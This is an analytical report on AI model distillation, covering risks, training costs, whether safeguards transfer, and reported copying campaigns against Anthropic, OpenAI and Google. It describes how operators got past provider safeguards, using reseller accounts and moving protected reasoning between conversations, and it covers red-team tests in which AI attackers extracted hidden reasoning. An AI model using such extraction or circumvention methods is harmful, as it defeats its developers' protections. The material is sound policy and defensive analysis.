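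Small models store fewer rare facts, which could limit their help with dangerous laboratory work, but a search tool would partly make up for this. A convincing test would give beginners harmless laboratory tasks that need skills similar to those used in dangerous work, and compare those who have a small model and the internet with those who have only the internet. Without such results, nobody can say with confidence whether small models are dangerous in this way.

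The evidence on autonomy is just as limited. AISI uses simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a long plan without human help, but the published results are for large models. The tests also begin after the attacker has gained initial access, and they don't cover whether a model could obtain money or computers, or keep itself running against its owner's wishes. SRLabs' laptop model finished its reviews without human prompting, which is a much easier kind of autonomy.

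### Do the teacher's safeguards carry over?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum all worry that a copied model can have the teacher's skills without its protections. The Forum's brief argues this but does not measure how often it happens.

A company can screen requests with a separate model, watch for suspicious accounts and ban customers, but these protections operate outside the model that answers. A student model can't learn them from the teacher's text, so its developer has to build new ones. AISI points out that nobody can impose such protections on everyone who downloads an open-weight model. This applies whether or not the model was distilled.

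Refusals are different, because they are part of the teacher's output, and a student trained on them can learn to refuse. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers produced less toxic text than their base models, so distillation can transfer some of the teacher's safety behavior. However, a developer who wants only the skills can discard refusals along with other unhelpful answers, and traces of ordinary programming work will contain few refusals anyway. In both cases, the student's behavior depends mostly on the model it started from and on any safety training its developer adds.

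Tests of finished models show that refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which don't state a malicious purpose. The Next Web reports that it also refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. In CAISI's biology test, it answered more of the sensitive questions than the US models did but fewer than other Chinese models.

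These figures compare models from different companies, each of which made its own choices about safety training. They don't compare a student with its teacher, so they can't show that distillation removed any safeguards. To test for that, researchers could distill one teacher into several copies of the same base model, keeping the refusals in some training sets and removing them from others. They could then measure how often each copy refuses, and whether equally capable copies differ in how easily they can be misused.

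Even if a student learns to refuse harmful requests, its refusals offer little protection against a determined attacker who has its parameters, because the attacker can modify the model to remove them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Inherited refusals would matter more if the student's developer kept the model on its own servers, where ordinary customers can't alter it and the developer can add monitoring.

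## Does distillation lower the cost floor or only copy what a large teacher paid for?

The students in OpenAI's hacking experiment learned from a teacher about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which came out of the company's largest training run. Teaching them was presumably cheap by comparison, but it required a teacher that OpenAI had already built. People disagree about whether this means distillation lowers the cost of capability or only copies capability that was already paid for.

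On the copying view, training the student is only the last and smallest expense of a project that includes training the teacher. Students improve because their teachers do, so if companies stop training larger models, small ones will eventually stop improving too. A commenter on Scher's study of catch-up progress argued that if distillation explains the fall in training compute, the implications for governance are less dire. The commenter gave the example of GPT-5, whose final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. One forecaster had expected OpenAI to need GPT-4.5 to make GPT-5. If so, the compute required for GPT-5 included the roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5.

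One view is that distillation lowers the cost floor because developers who copy a teacher's capability don't have to pay for its training again, and security depends on what the next actor must pay. Scher therefore counts distilled models when estimating how quickly others can catch up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation as a threat to rules based on training compute, because it gives developers comparable capabilities for much less compute and may keep them below the legal thresholds. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

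Byrnes holds a third view, that studying language models won't reveal the cost floor. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that a different kind of AI will need neither a teacher nor a large computer.

### What the next actor pays

Suppose that a teacher costs T to train and that each student costs S, which covers its base model and its tuning. If the teacher serves k students, then

average cost per student = T / k + S

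Someone who wants one more student doesn't have to pay any of T:

cost to the next actor = S + a

Here a is the price of access to the teacher's outputs. The copying view is about T, the cost of the teacher, which someone has to pay before the student can exist. The lower-floor view is about S + a, which is all that anyone pays once the teacher exists. The two views are compatible because they are about different costs. The average cost matters to a company deciding whether a new teacher is worth training, which is the decision Busbridge and colleagues studied. It doesn't help in assessing security risk, because an attacker doesn't have to contribute to the cost of the teacher.

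Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about as much as Grok 4, and activates a trillion parameters for each token. The student has 30 billion parameters. Its developer pretrains it on 15 trillion tokens, then tunes it on 10 billion tokens of text the teacher generated. The dollar figures again assume H100 chips that run at half their peak speed and rent for $2.50 an hour.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Cost |
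|---|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher | Assumed | 5 × 10²⁶ | $690 million |
| Pretrain the student's base model | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | $3.8 million |
| Generate the teacher's text | 2 × 10¹² × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²² | $28,000 |
| Tune the student on it | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10²¹ | $2,500 |

If the teacher has only one student, the average compute per student is 5.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly all of it for the teacher. With about 185 students, each student's share of the teacher's compute equals the compute for the student itself, and with 10,000 students that share is under 2% of the total per student. The next actor to train a student uses about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in every case.

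Pretraining the base model accounts for 99% of that. Developers often publish base models of this size for anyone to download, and starting from one takes only 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, or about $30,000 of computing. That is 125 times less compute than starting with a new base model, and about 23,000 times less than the teacher took. Chips usually generate text well below half their peak speed, so the real cost could be several times higher, but a small company or a criminal group could still afford it.

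Ten billion tokens may be too few for the best results. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Its training data included about 5.2 million mathematics answers written by two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and by gpt-oss-120b. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, they would total 52 billion tokens for mathematics alone. Using 50 billion tokens in the example would raise the compute for generating text and tuning to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, still 4% of what the base model took.

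Some projects have spent far less. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter VibeThinker-1.5B cost under $8,000 to develop and beat DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME competition. At the rental price above, $8,000 would pay for only about 640 billion tokens of pretraining, so the figure almost certainly leaves out the base model. It is a good estimate of what the next developer would pay for a narrow skill, but it is far below the full cost of making such a model possible.

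The example also assumes that a model of this size can learn the capability from text. That assumption seems safe for competition mathematics, but nobody has shown that it holds for a long attack on a well-defended network. No amount of tuning would give the student an ability that depends on more facts than it can store.

### Who reaches a capability first

Cheaper training doesn't necessarily help small developers overtake large ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. The performance p that a developer can reach by spending i dollars is

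p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into computation, and f_a converts computation into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a.

The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year. In 2017, training a program to correctly classify 93% of the photos in ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. The largest investors therefore reach a new capability first. Mid-sized companies can afford it next, then individuals, and by then the largest investors have something better. Since dangerous capabilities probably require high performance, Pilz and colleagues expect most of them to spread in the same order.

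In the basic model, everyone benefits equally from new methods and can use only models they trained themselves. Distillation breaks both assumptions. Suppose a leader trains with 1,000 times as much compute as a follower. An algorithm that makes training ten times as efficient for both leaves the leader's thousandfold advantage unchanged. A teacher model that makes the follower's training ten times as efficient cuts that advantage to a hundredfold, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from and so gains little. Distillation thus produces a large access effect but only a small performance effect at the frontier. It shortens the time between the first model with a capability and cheap copies of it, but on its own it rarely changes which developer reaches the capability first.

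Pilz and colleagues consider this interval critical because it gives governments and companies time to prepare. A company whose model is unusually good at finding software flaws can help others fix them before weaker models find the same ones. This works less well where attack is easier than defense. A very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed, so a short interval is more worrying in biology than in software.

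Leaders can also lose their advantage at a performance ceiling, where a better model is no longer more useful. If a certain level of skill is enough to cause a disaster, being far beyond that level doesn't help much unless the leaders can use their better models for defense.

### How the floor depends on the teacher

The next actor's options depend on what the owner does with the teacher. The costs below continue the example and assume a free base model is available.

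| The teacher | Least cost to the next actor | Can the floor rise again? |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner publishes the parameters | A download and the cost of running the model, or about $30,000 to make a small copy | Not for anyone who has the parameters |
| Its owner sells access | About $500,000 for 10 billion tokens at GPT-6 Astra's price, and $2,500 for tuning | Yes, until the outputs or a capable student spread |
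| Its owner keeps it internal | Up to $690 million, minus what published research and leaks save | It is still high, but a theft could lower it overnight |
| Nobody builds it | Around $690 million for the training run, plus the research | A ban could raise it, but better methods and chips keep lowering it |

If the teacher is open-weight, distillation only makes the capability cheaper to run. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 H100 chips to hold it, and renting 16 of them costs $40 an hour. A 30-billion-parameter student can run on a home graphics card. Pilz and colleagues call the spread of published parameters irreversible, which seems right. A government could still raise the running cost for some users by making hardware or hosting harder to get. Defenders could also make the capability less useful, for example by fixing the flaws that the model can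 exploit.

If an open-weight model already has a dangerous capability, a halt to larger training runs may prevent worse ones from appearing but can't withdraw the one already released.

**Teachers sold as a service.** The access price, a, includes more than the tokens. If a developer throws away nine answers out of ten, the $500,000 becomes $5 million. A company that forbids copying can add to the cost by closing accounts or hiding reasoning traces, and it can also withdraw the model. None of this affects outputs that someone has already collected. Yang and colleagues published the training data for their Nvidia model, so anyone can now learn from its teachers' answers without running the teachers. Those teachers were open-weight, but a collection of a closed model's answers could spread in the same way.

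A teacher's old outputs can become more useful over time, because a developer can use the same 10 billion tokens to tune next year's better base model. But once the teacher is withdrawn, the developer can't use it to answer new questions or grade the student's own attempts. This rules out on-policy distillation and limits the student to what the saved outputs cover.

The access price could also rise if models change how they reason. Current models do much of their reasoning in text. Redwood Research points out that if future models instead reason mainly through internal numbers that never become text, copying them from their visible outputs might be much less efficient, because the student would have to learn more processing that those outputs don't show.

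When a laboratory keeps a teacher model to itself, outsiders can't distill it, but they may learn that the capability is possible. Pilz and colleagues note that new methods spread between companies through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Competitors, governments or major terrorist groups may also try to steal the parameters. The laboratory can make a copy for about $30,000, while an outsider might have to spend $690 million, and the difference gives a rough idea of what a theft would be worth.

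The capability can also spread when a company that doesn't want to release its largest model distills it into a smaller one and sells access to that. Outsiders can then use the smaller model, which has some of the original's skills, as a teacher. Whether those skills include dangerous ones depends on the text the company used for the distillation.

The view that distillation only copies existing capabilities is strongest if nobody builds better teachers. There would then be no outputs to buy or steal, so the cost floor for a new capability would be the cost of achieving it for the first time. Existing small models would keep improving for a while, since they haven't fully caught up with today's best models. After that, progress would have to come from better methods, human-written data or reinforcement learning.

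Training costs could fall much more slowly. By Byrnes's figures, the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about 1.7-fold a year in a project that trained mainly on web text. If chips got no cheaper, the cost of a $690 million training run would take 13 years to fall to $690,000 at that rate, compared with two and a half years at Scher's median rate of 16-fold a year. But Scher's rate applies to capabilities some model already has, and the slower rate comes from a single project with modest goals, so the 13-year figure is only an illustration.

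Even a slow fall in cost matters if a pause in development is supposed to last. Pilz and colleagues think that leading developers could pause together while only a few of them can build a dangerous model. Over time, lower costs would let more actors build one, which they call the access effect, and an extended pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of computing. They doubt that even these measures would fully control the spread.

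### Can a student pass its teachers?

The view that distillation only copies the teacher would be much weaker if students could keep improving after matching their teachers. Imitation does little to push a student past its teacher, although a few students in earlier experiments did surpass theirs. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit built in, because the reward comes from a checker rather than the teacher.

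In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) followed one student through distillation and then reinforcement learning. The student was Alibaba's open 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has 671 billion parameters. After distillation, they applied reinforcement learning to one subject at a time.

| Test | Student before reinforcement learning | Student after it | Teacher |
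|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 63.1% | 74.6% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 81.1% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 34.5% | 43.1% | 57.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.3% | 69.6% | 81.0% |

The student outscored a teacher almost 50 times its size on programming contests but scored well below it on software engineering and science. The teacher was also about seven months old when the paper came out, so outscoring it on contests did not put the student ahead of the best models at the time.

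Later small models show a similar pattern. An Nvidia model built by Yang and colleagues reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, and on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Only one open-weight model had done both before, and it was one of the Nvidia model's teachers. However, the Nvidia model solved 21.1% of command-line tasks, while a Qwen model of similar size solved 40.5%.

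Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, trained an open 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model on several solutions to each problem from stronger teachers. They then used reinforcement learning, dropping problems the model always or never solved and giving the most weight to those it solved about half the time. The model scored 76.4% on 400 olympiad-level problems, compared with 78.3% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 and 82.5% for the still larger GLM-5. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning with checkable answers can fit into a small model, while broad knowledge needs many parameters. That agrees with the evidence on how models store facts.

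### New results from cheap models

On a few problems, small or cheap models have beaten every earlier result. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used an 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 to search for better solutions to open mathematical problems. The student wrote programs, a checker scored their output, and the best programs became starting points for further attempts. One task was to fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. Google's AlphaEvolve, which used much stronger Gemini models, had reached 2.63586276, and another system using several leading closed models had reached 2.63598283. The student reached 2.63598308, and it also improved on AlphaEvolve's result for a second problem. The gains are tiny, but no teacher could have shown the student these solutions, because nobody had found them.

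In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on the single problem it was trying to solve. Each problem took 50 rounds of 512 attempts and cost about $500. Because one great solution was enough, the training strongly favored the best attempts, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is designed to raise the average score. The model set a new record on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also wrote a program for one type of graphics chip that ran about twice as fast as the best human entry in a competition.

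The cost of going beyond a teacher in this way is S + a + R, where R is the cost of the reinforcement learning. If R is far below the cost of reaching the same result with a larger model, distillation helps lower the first-achievement cost as well as the reproduction cost. R was that low in these experiments, but the tasks and methods were unusually favorable. The methods needed an automatic score that rises gradually as a solution improves, and each produced a solution to one problem rather than a general ability.

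### Limits of reinforcement learning

It is also unclear how often reinforcement learning gives a model a new ability. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. A base model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100. If training raises that rate to 80%, the model is far more useful, but it still solves only what the base model could have solved given enough attempts.

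*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which standard reinforcement learning often improved a model's first attempt without widening the range of problems it could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed that range. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, so it needs some other help. That could be a teacher's solution or, as the paper's title suggests, a well-chosen sequence of easier problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes what reinforcement learning adds as still under debate, and cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so.

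For an attacker, the distinction may not matter much. A model that writes a working exploit once in a thousand attempts is less dangerous than one that does so every time, even if both can solve the task.

Reinforcement learning also brings diminishing returns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes them with a curve:

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

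R_C is the success rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the rate approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 40%, has a ceiling of 60% and B is 1, it reaches 50% at C_mid and 58% at nine times C_mid.

The ceiling depends on the training method, and a larger model seems to get more out of the same training. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a much larger model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model after a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer who can afford a larger model may therefore still reach a new capability first.

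No small student has passed the best models across a broad range of work. In October 2026 the best model scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, and the best small ones scored about 20. The view that distillation only copies the teacher therefore still describes general ability fairly well. It is weakest for skills that a computer can check easily. Hacking is partly such a skill, because a program can test whether an exploit works, and a little reinforcement learning raised the scores of OpenAI's student models considerably. Checking a laboratory procedure in biology usually means carrying it out, so a halt to larger models would probably hold back small models' biological abilities more than their hacking abilities.

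### A different kind of AI

These costs apply only if developers keep using language models. Byrnes expects that language models will never run large projects, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue, without human help. Humans can do this, so some algorithm must be able to. Byrnes argues that the algorithm must also be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome, and because people invented science and computers with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah.

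Byrnes guesses that an AI of this kind could be trained and run at human level on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. If the 2022 figure is 10²⁴ FLOP, the new AI would need 10²¹, about half of what it took to tune the student in the example. Tens of thousands of actors could afford to train one, and knowing where the large data centers are would help governments only slightly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes expects that such an AI would not rely on training data for its abilities, so it wouldn't need a teacher either.

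The brain is good evidence that a very different learning algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that people will find one soon or that it will run on a gaming graphics card. *Foom & Doom 1* refers readers to another essay for the reasoning behind the compute estimate, which rests on disputed opinions about what the brain computes.

Byrnes answers the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful method by arguing that some valuable ideas take a long time to find. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had solved despite a $1 million prize. Byrnes also expects language models to be no more important to finding the new method than earlier research tools were. If that is wrong and language models do find it, the first achievement will have depended on very large models, though later copies would still be cheap.

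Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. A new kind of AI might share most of this history with today's models or very little. The essay predicts that it will use neural networks, as the brain does, and probably deep learning. The later it branches off, the more likely existing models could still teach it and large computers would still be an advantage.

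Even without such a discovery, studying language models can only put an upper limit on the floor, because a project's success shows that its cost was enough, not that it was necessary. Narrow scientific models can take far less compute to train than language models. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same period. They warn that similar tools for biological design could play a crucial role in developing weapons. Such a tool needs no language model as its teacher, and training one with as much compute as AlphaFold would cost about $140 at the rental price used here.

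## Can copying be prevented, and do compute limits cover copied models?

The cheapest way to copy a closed model is to collect its outputs, so its owner can make copying harder by turning away suspicious customers and hiding the model's reasoning traces. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that Chinese companies were getting around such measures, and both have since tightened them. Governments can also regulate the copies, but most existing rules apply to models that took far more compute to train than a typical student model does.

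### Reported copying campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it alleges that the companies got access through resellers, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of other customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

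Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fit its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

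In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run a larger campaign (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the US think tank SCSP, Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave higher numbers still and named seven companies.

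| Company | Anthropic's count in February 2026 | Anthropic's count in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count | |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
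| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges probably include many of the 28.8 million from June, because the periods overlap. Exchange counts are also a poor way to compare companies, because the companies used exchanges differently. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their models had written them. They saved some of these exchanges for training, but others only served customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. SenseTime, the seventh company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic gives no exchange count for SenseTime.

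OpenAI reported a separate campaign on September 30. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators got its models to reveal protected reasoning without breaking the company's encryption or entering its databases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity began on July 1 and grew to 16,000 requests from 4,000 users over two days in late July, though some of these attempts may have failed. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but it gave no technical evidence and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

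Google has also complained of copying. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mentions one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini.

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and reported no reply. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's Ministry of Commerce did respond, calling the US allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too. Tian Feng told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". He is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also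 accused three months later.

SCSP points out that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic cites the campaigns as a reason for controls on chip exports. Still, both companies describe operators moving protected reasoning from one conversation into another to make it readable, and in August outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar weakness. The method therefore probably worked, and somebody probably used it. The agreement between the two companies is weaker evidence against Moonshot specifically, since US developers share information about suspected campaigns and may not have reached their conclusions independently.

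### How much the copying helped

Even an accurate count would measure only how much text a company collected. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that its Chinese rivals' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security, a US law and policy site, argues more cautiously that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone.

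Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how large the benefit is by asking whether a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute could keep up. Its most direct evidence comes from models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. This training improved Qwen2.5 models' scores on GPQA Diamond about as much as several times more pretraining compute would have, and their scores on MATH as much as several orders of magnitude more would have. Epoch AI considers this difference suspicious, because a gain that depends so heavily on the benchmark is weak evidence of the models' general ability.

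Broader comparisons suggest a smaller benefit. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons. But these examples concern tokens and parameters, neither of which converts directly into training compute.

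Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. It adds that a laboratory that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task would still have to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

The reported campaigns collected enough text to matter. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges would yield only 1.2 billion tokens, while Alibaba's 151 million would yield 1.2 trillion, more than a hundred times what the 30-billion-parameter student in the worked example used. These estimates are rough because some exchanges were much longer or more useful than others.

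The timing of China's progress is a reason not to credit too much of it to these campaigns. SCSP estimates that the best Chinese model trailed the best US model by 26 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. Most of the catching up happened more than a year before Anthropic's first report. Earlier copying could have gone unnoticed, but so could much original engineering. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says it isn't possible to separate them from the effect of distillation using converging benchmark scores.

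Anthropic's counts are also hard to connect to particular small models. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Qwen 3.5 Flash came out in February 2026 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April, so the exchanges counted from May to July came too late to help train the original versions of either. If Claude's text did help train those versions, Alibaba must have collected it earlier, in amounts that Anthropic has not published.

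Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 has prompted a similar dispute. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for the US government's claim that the model was produced by distillation, and that some highlighted its technical innovations. Both explanations could be true, because a company can improve a model's design and also train it on a rival's answers.

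The most worrying case involves hacking. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu turned public data on software flaws into hacking challenges and collected solutions from another US company's best model. According to 日本時事新聞, a Japanese government AI safety body found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable at writing attack code as its predecessor. The improvement is consistent with successful copying, but more reinforcement learning or a better base model could also have produced it. To measure how much the copied solutions helped, Zhipu would have to train the same model without them and compare the two.

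### Defenses for closed models

Anthropic and OpenAI focus on protecting reasoning traces because these are especially useful for training. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) reports an Anthropic experiment in which a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces scored 80.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full traces therefore made copying less effective, but the student was still capable. How much it learned from the summaries is unclear without its score before distillation.

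Anthropic's newer defenses have three parts:

- It restricts what developers can do with Claude's encrypted reasoning. They can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation and keep using the reasoning that followed. On several recent models this applies only to new accounts, but Anthropic's support page says that it applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
- Two stages of classifiers, separate models that screen the traffic, look for attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.
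- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic charges them for the requests it blocks.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. A Reuters report published in Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens.

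Which end of that range is right matters a great deal. A 90% cut to a 100-billion-token campaign would leave 10 billion tokens, as many as the student in the worked example needed. A 99% cut would leave 1 billion, a quarter of what Epoch AI says was enough to distill R1. For a campaign of 1.2 trillion tokens, even a 99% cut would leave 12 billion. These totals include ordinary text as well as reasoning, so they show only the rough scale. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects on its own systems, so its figure would leave out any method it hasn't noticed and might leave out conversations that resellers saved and sold.

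OpenAI instead measured the success rate of simulated attacks. 日本時事新聞 reports that six AI models acted as attackers, with access only to what an outside customer would see, and changed their approach based on the target's answers.

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, with its original defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier answer | 54.0% | 0.2% |
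| Reasoning behind the current answer | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At these rates, 16,000 attempts to extract earlier reasoning would have succeeded about 8,600 times against the older model and 32 times against the newer one. Real campaigns may do better or worse. Human attackers can spend months looking for a weakness that the six models missed, then use it thousands of times before OpenAI notices. Both the model and its defenses changed, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop. OpenAI has started adding some of the new defenses to the older model, and it could separate the two effects by repeating the test on that model.

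OpenAI also looks for groups of accounts that act together, and closes between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week. Its terms of use that took effect on November 20 forbid customers from using its models to write, grade or select training data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. Companies that resell direct access need OpenAI's approval. These terms give OpenAI clearer grounds for closing accounts, but are unlikely to deter people who sign up with false identities.

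Defenses against copying can inconvenience legitimate customers. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that AI companies have had mixed success against misuse and must balance prevention against easy access to their products. Developers who shorten or edit a conversation with OpenAI's newer models can lose the reasoning that followed, which makes answers slower, more expensive and sometimes worse. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. A company that doesn't block distillers keeps that revenue, so competition discourages strong defenses.

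Distillers can also switch to a less protected model. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model. If that is right, the safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu still got the data elsewhere. The access price in the cost-floor calculation, *a*, is the price of the cheapest adequate teacher, so protecting one model doesn't raise it much while other models of similar ability are easier to copy.

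Further training of the student can also partly undo some defenses, and no company can hide a model's final answers from the customers who pay for them.

### Open-weight teachers

None of these defenses applies to an open-weight teacher. Whoever downloads the model runs it on their own computers, so its developer sees no requests, can't limit the number of answers and has no account to close. The user can read every reasoning trace in full and use any form of distillation. Many open-weight licenses also permit distillation.

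DeepSeek published R1's parameters along with students it had trained itself. The students' scores on the AIME mathematics competition show the limits of copying into very small models. R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter student 72.6%, the 7-billion-parameter student 55.5% and the 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

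Protecting closed models therefore limits access to their capabilities only until an open-weight model reaches the same level. In 2026 that has usually taken several months, though the time varies by skill. Better defenses might lengthen this delay, because some open-weight models may owe part of their strength to text from closed ones. Researchers could test this by checking whether the delay grows after the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their strongest protections, but a change in chip supply could also lengthen it.

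### US government action

US officials have treated copying mainly as a matter of competition with China. The think tank CNAS (2026) limits its definition of adversarial distillation to copying from US systems on behalf of foreign adversaries, so the definition would not cover the same copying by an American criminal group. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term more broadly.

The White House accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model in the summer of 2026. In September, several US agencies issued a joint advisory that, according to 日本時事新聞, named six Chinese AI companies and described their copying as industrial in scale. China's Ministry of Commerce responded by threatening countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. An advisory can tell developers what to look for, but it doesn't make a distilled model illegal or require anyone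 to test it. In November, OpenAI was still calling for a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign groups that extract capabilities from US models.

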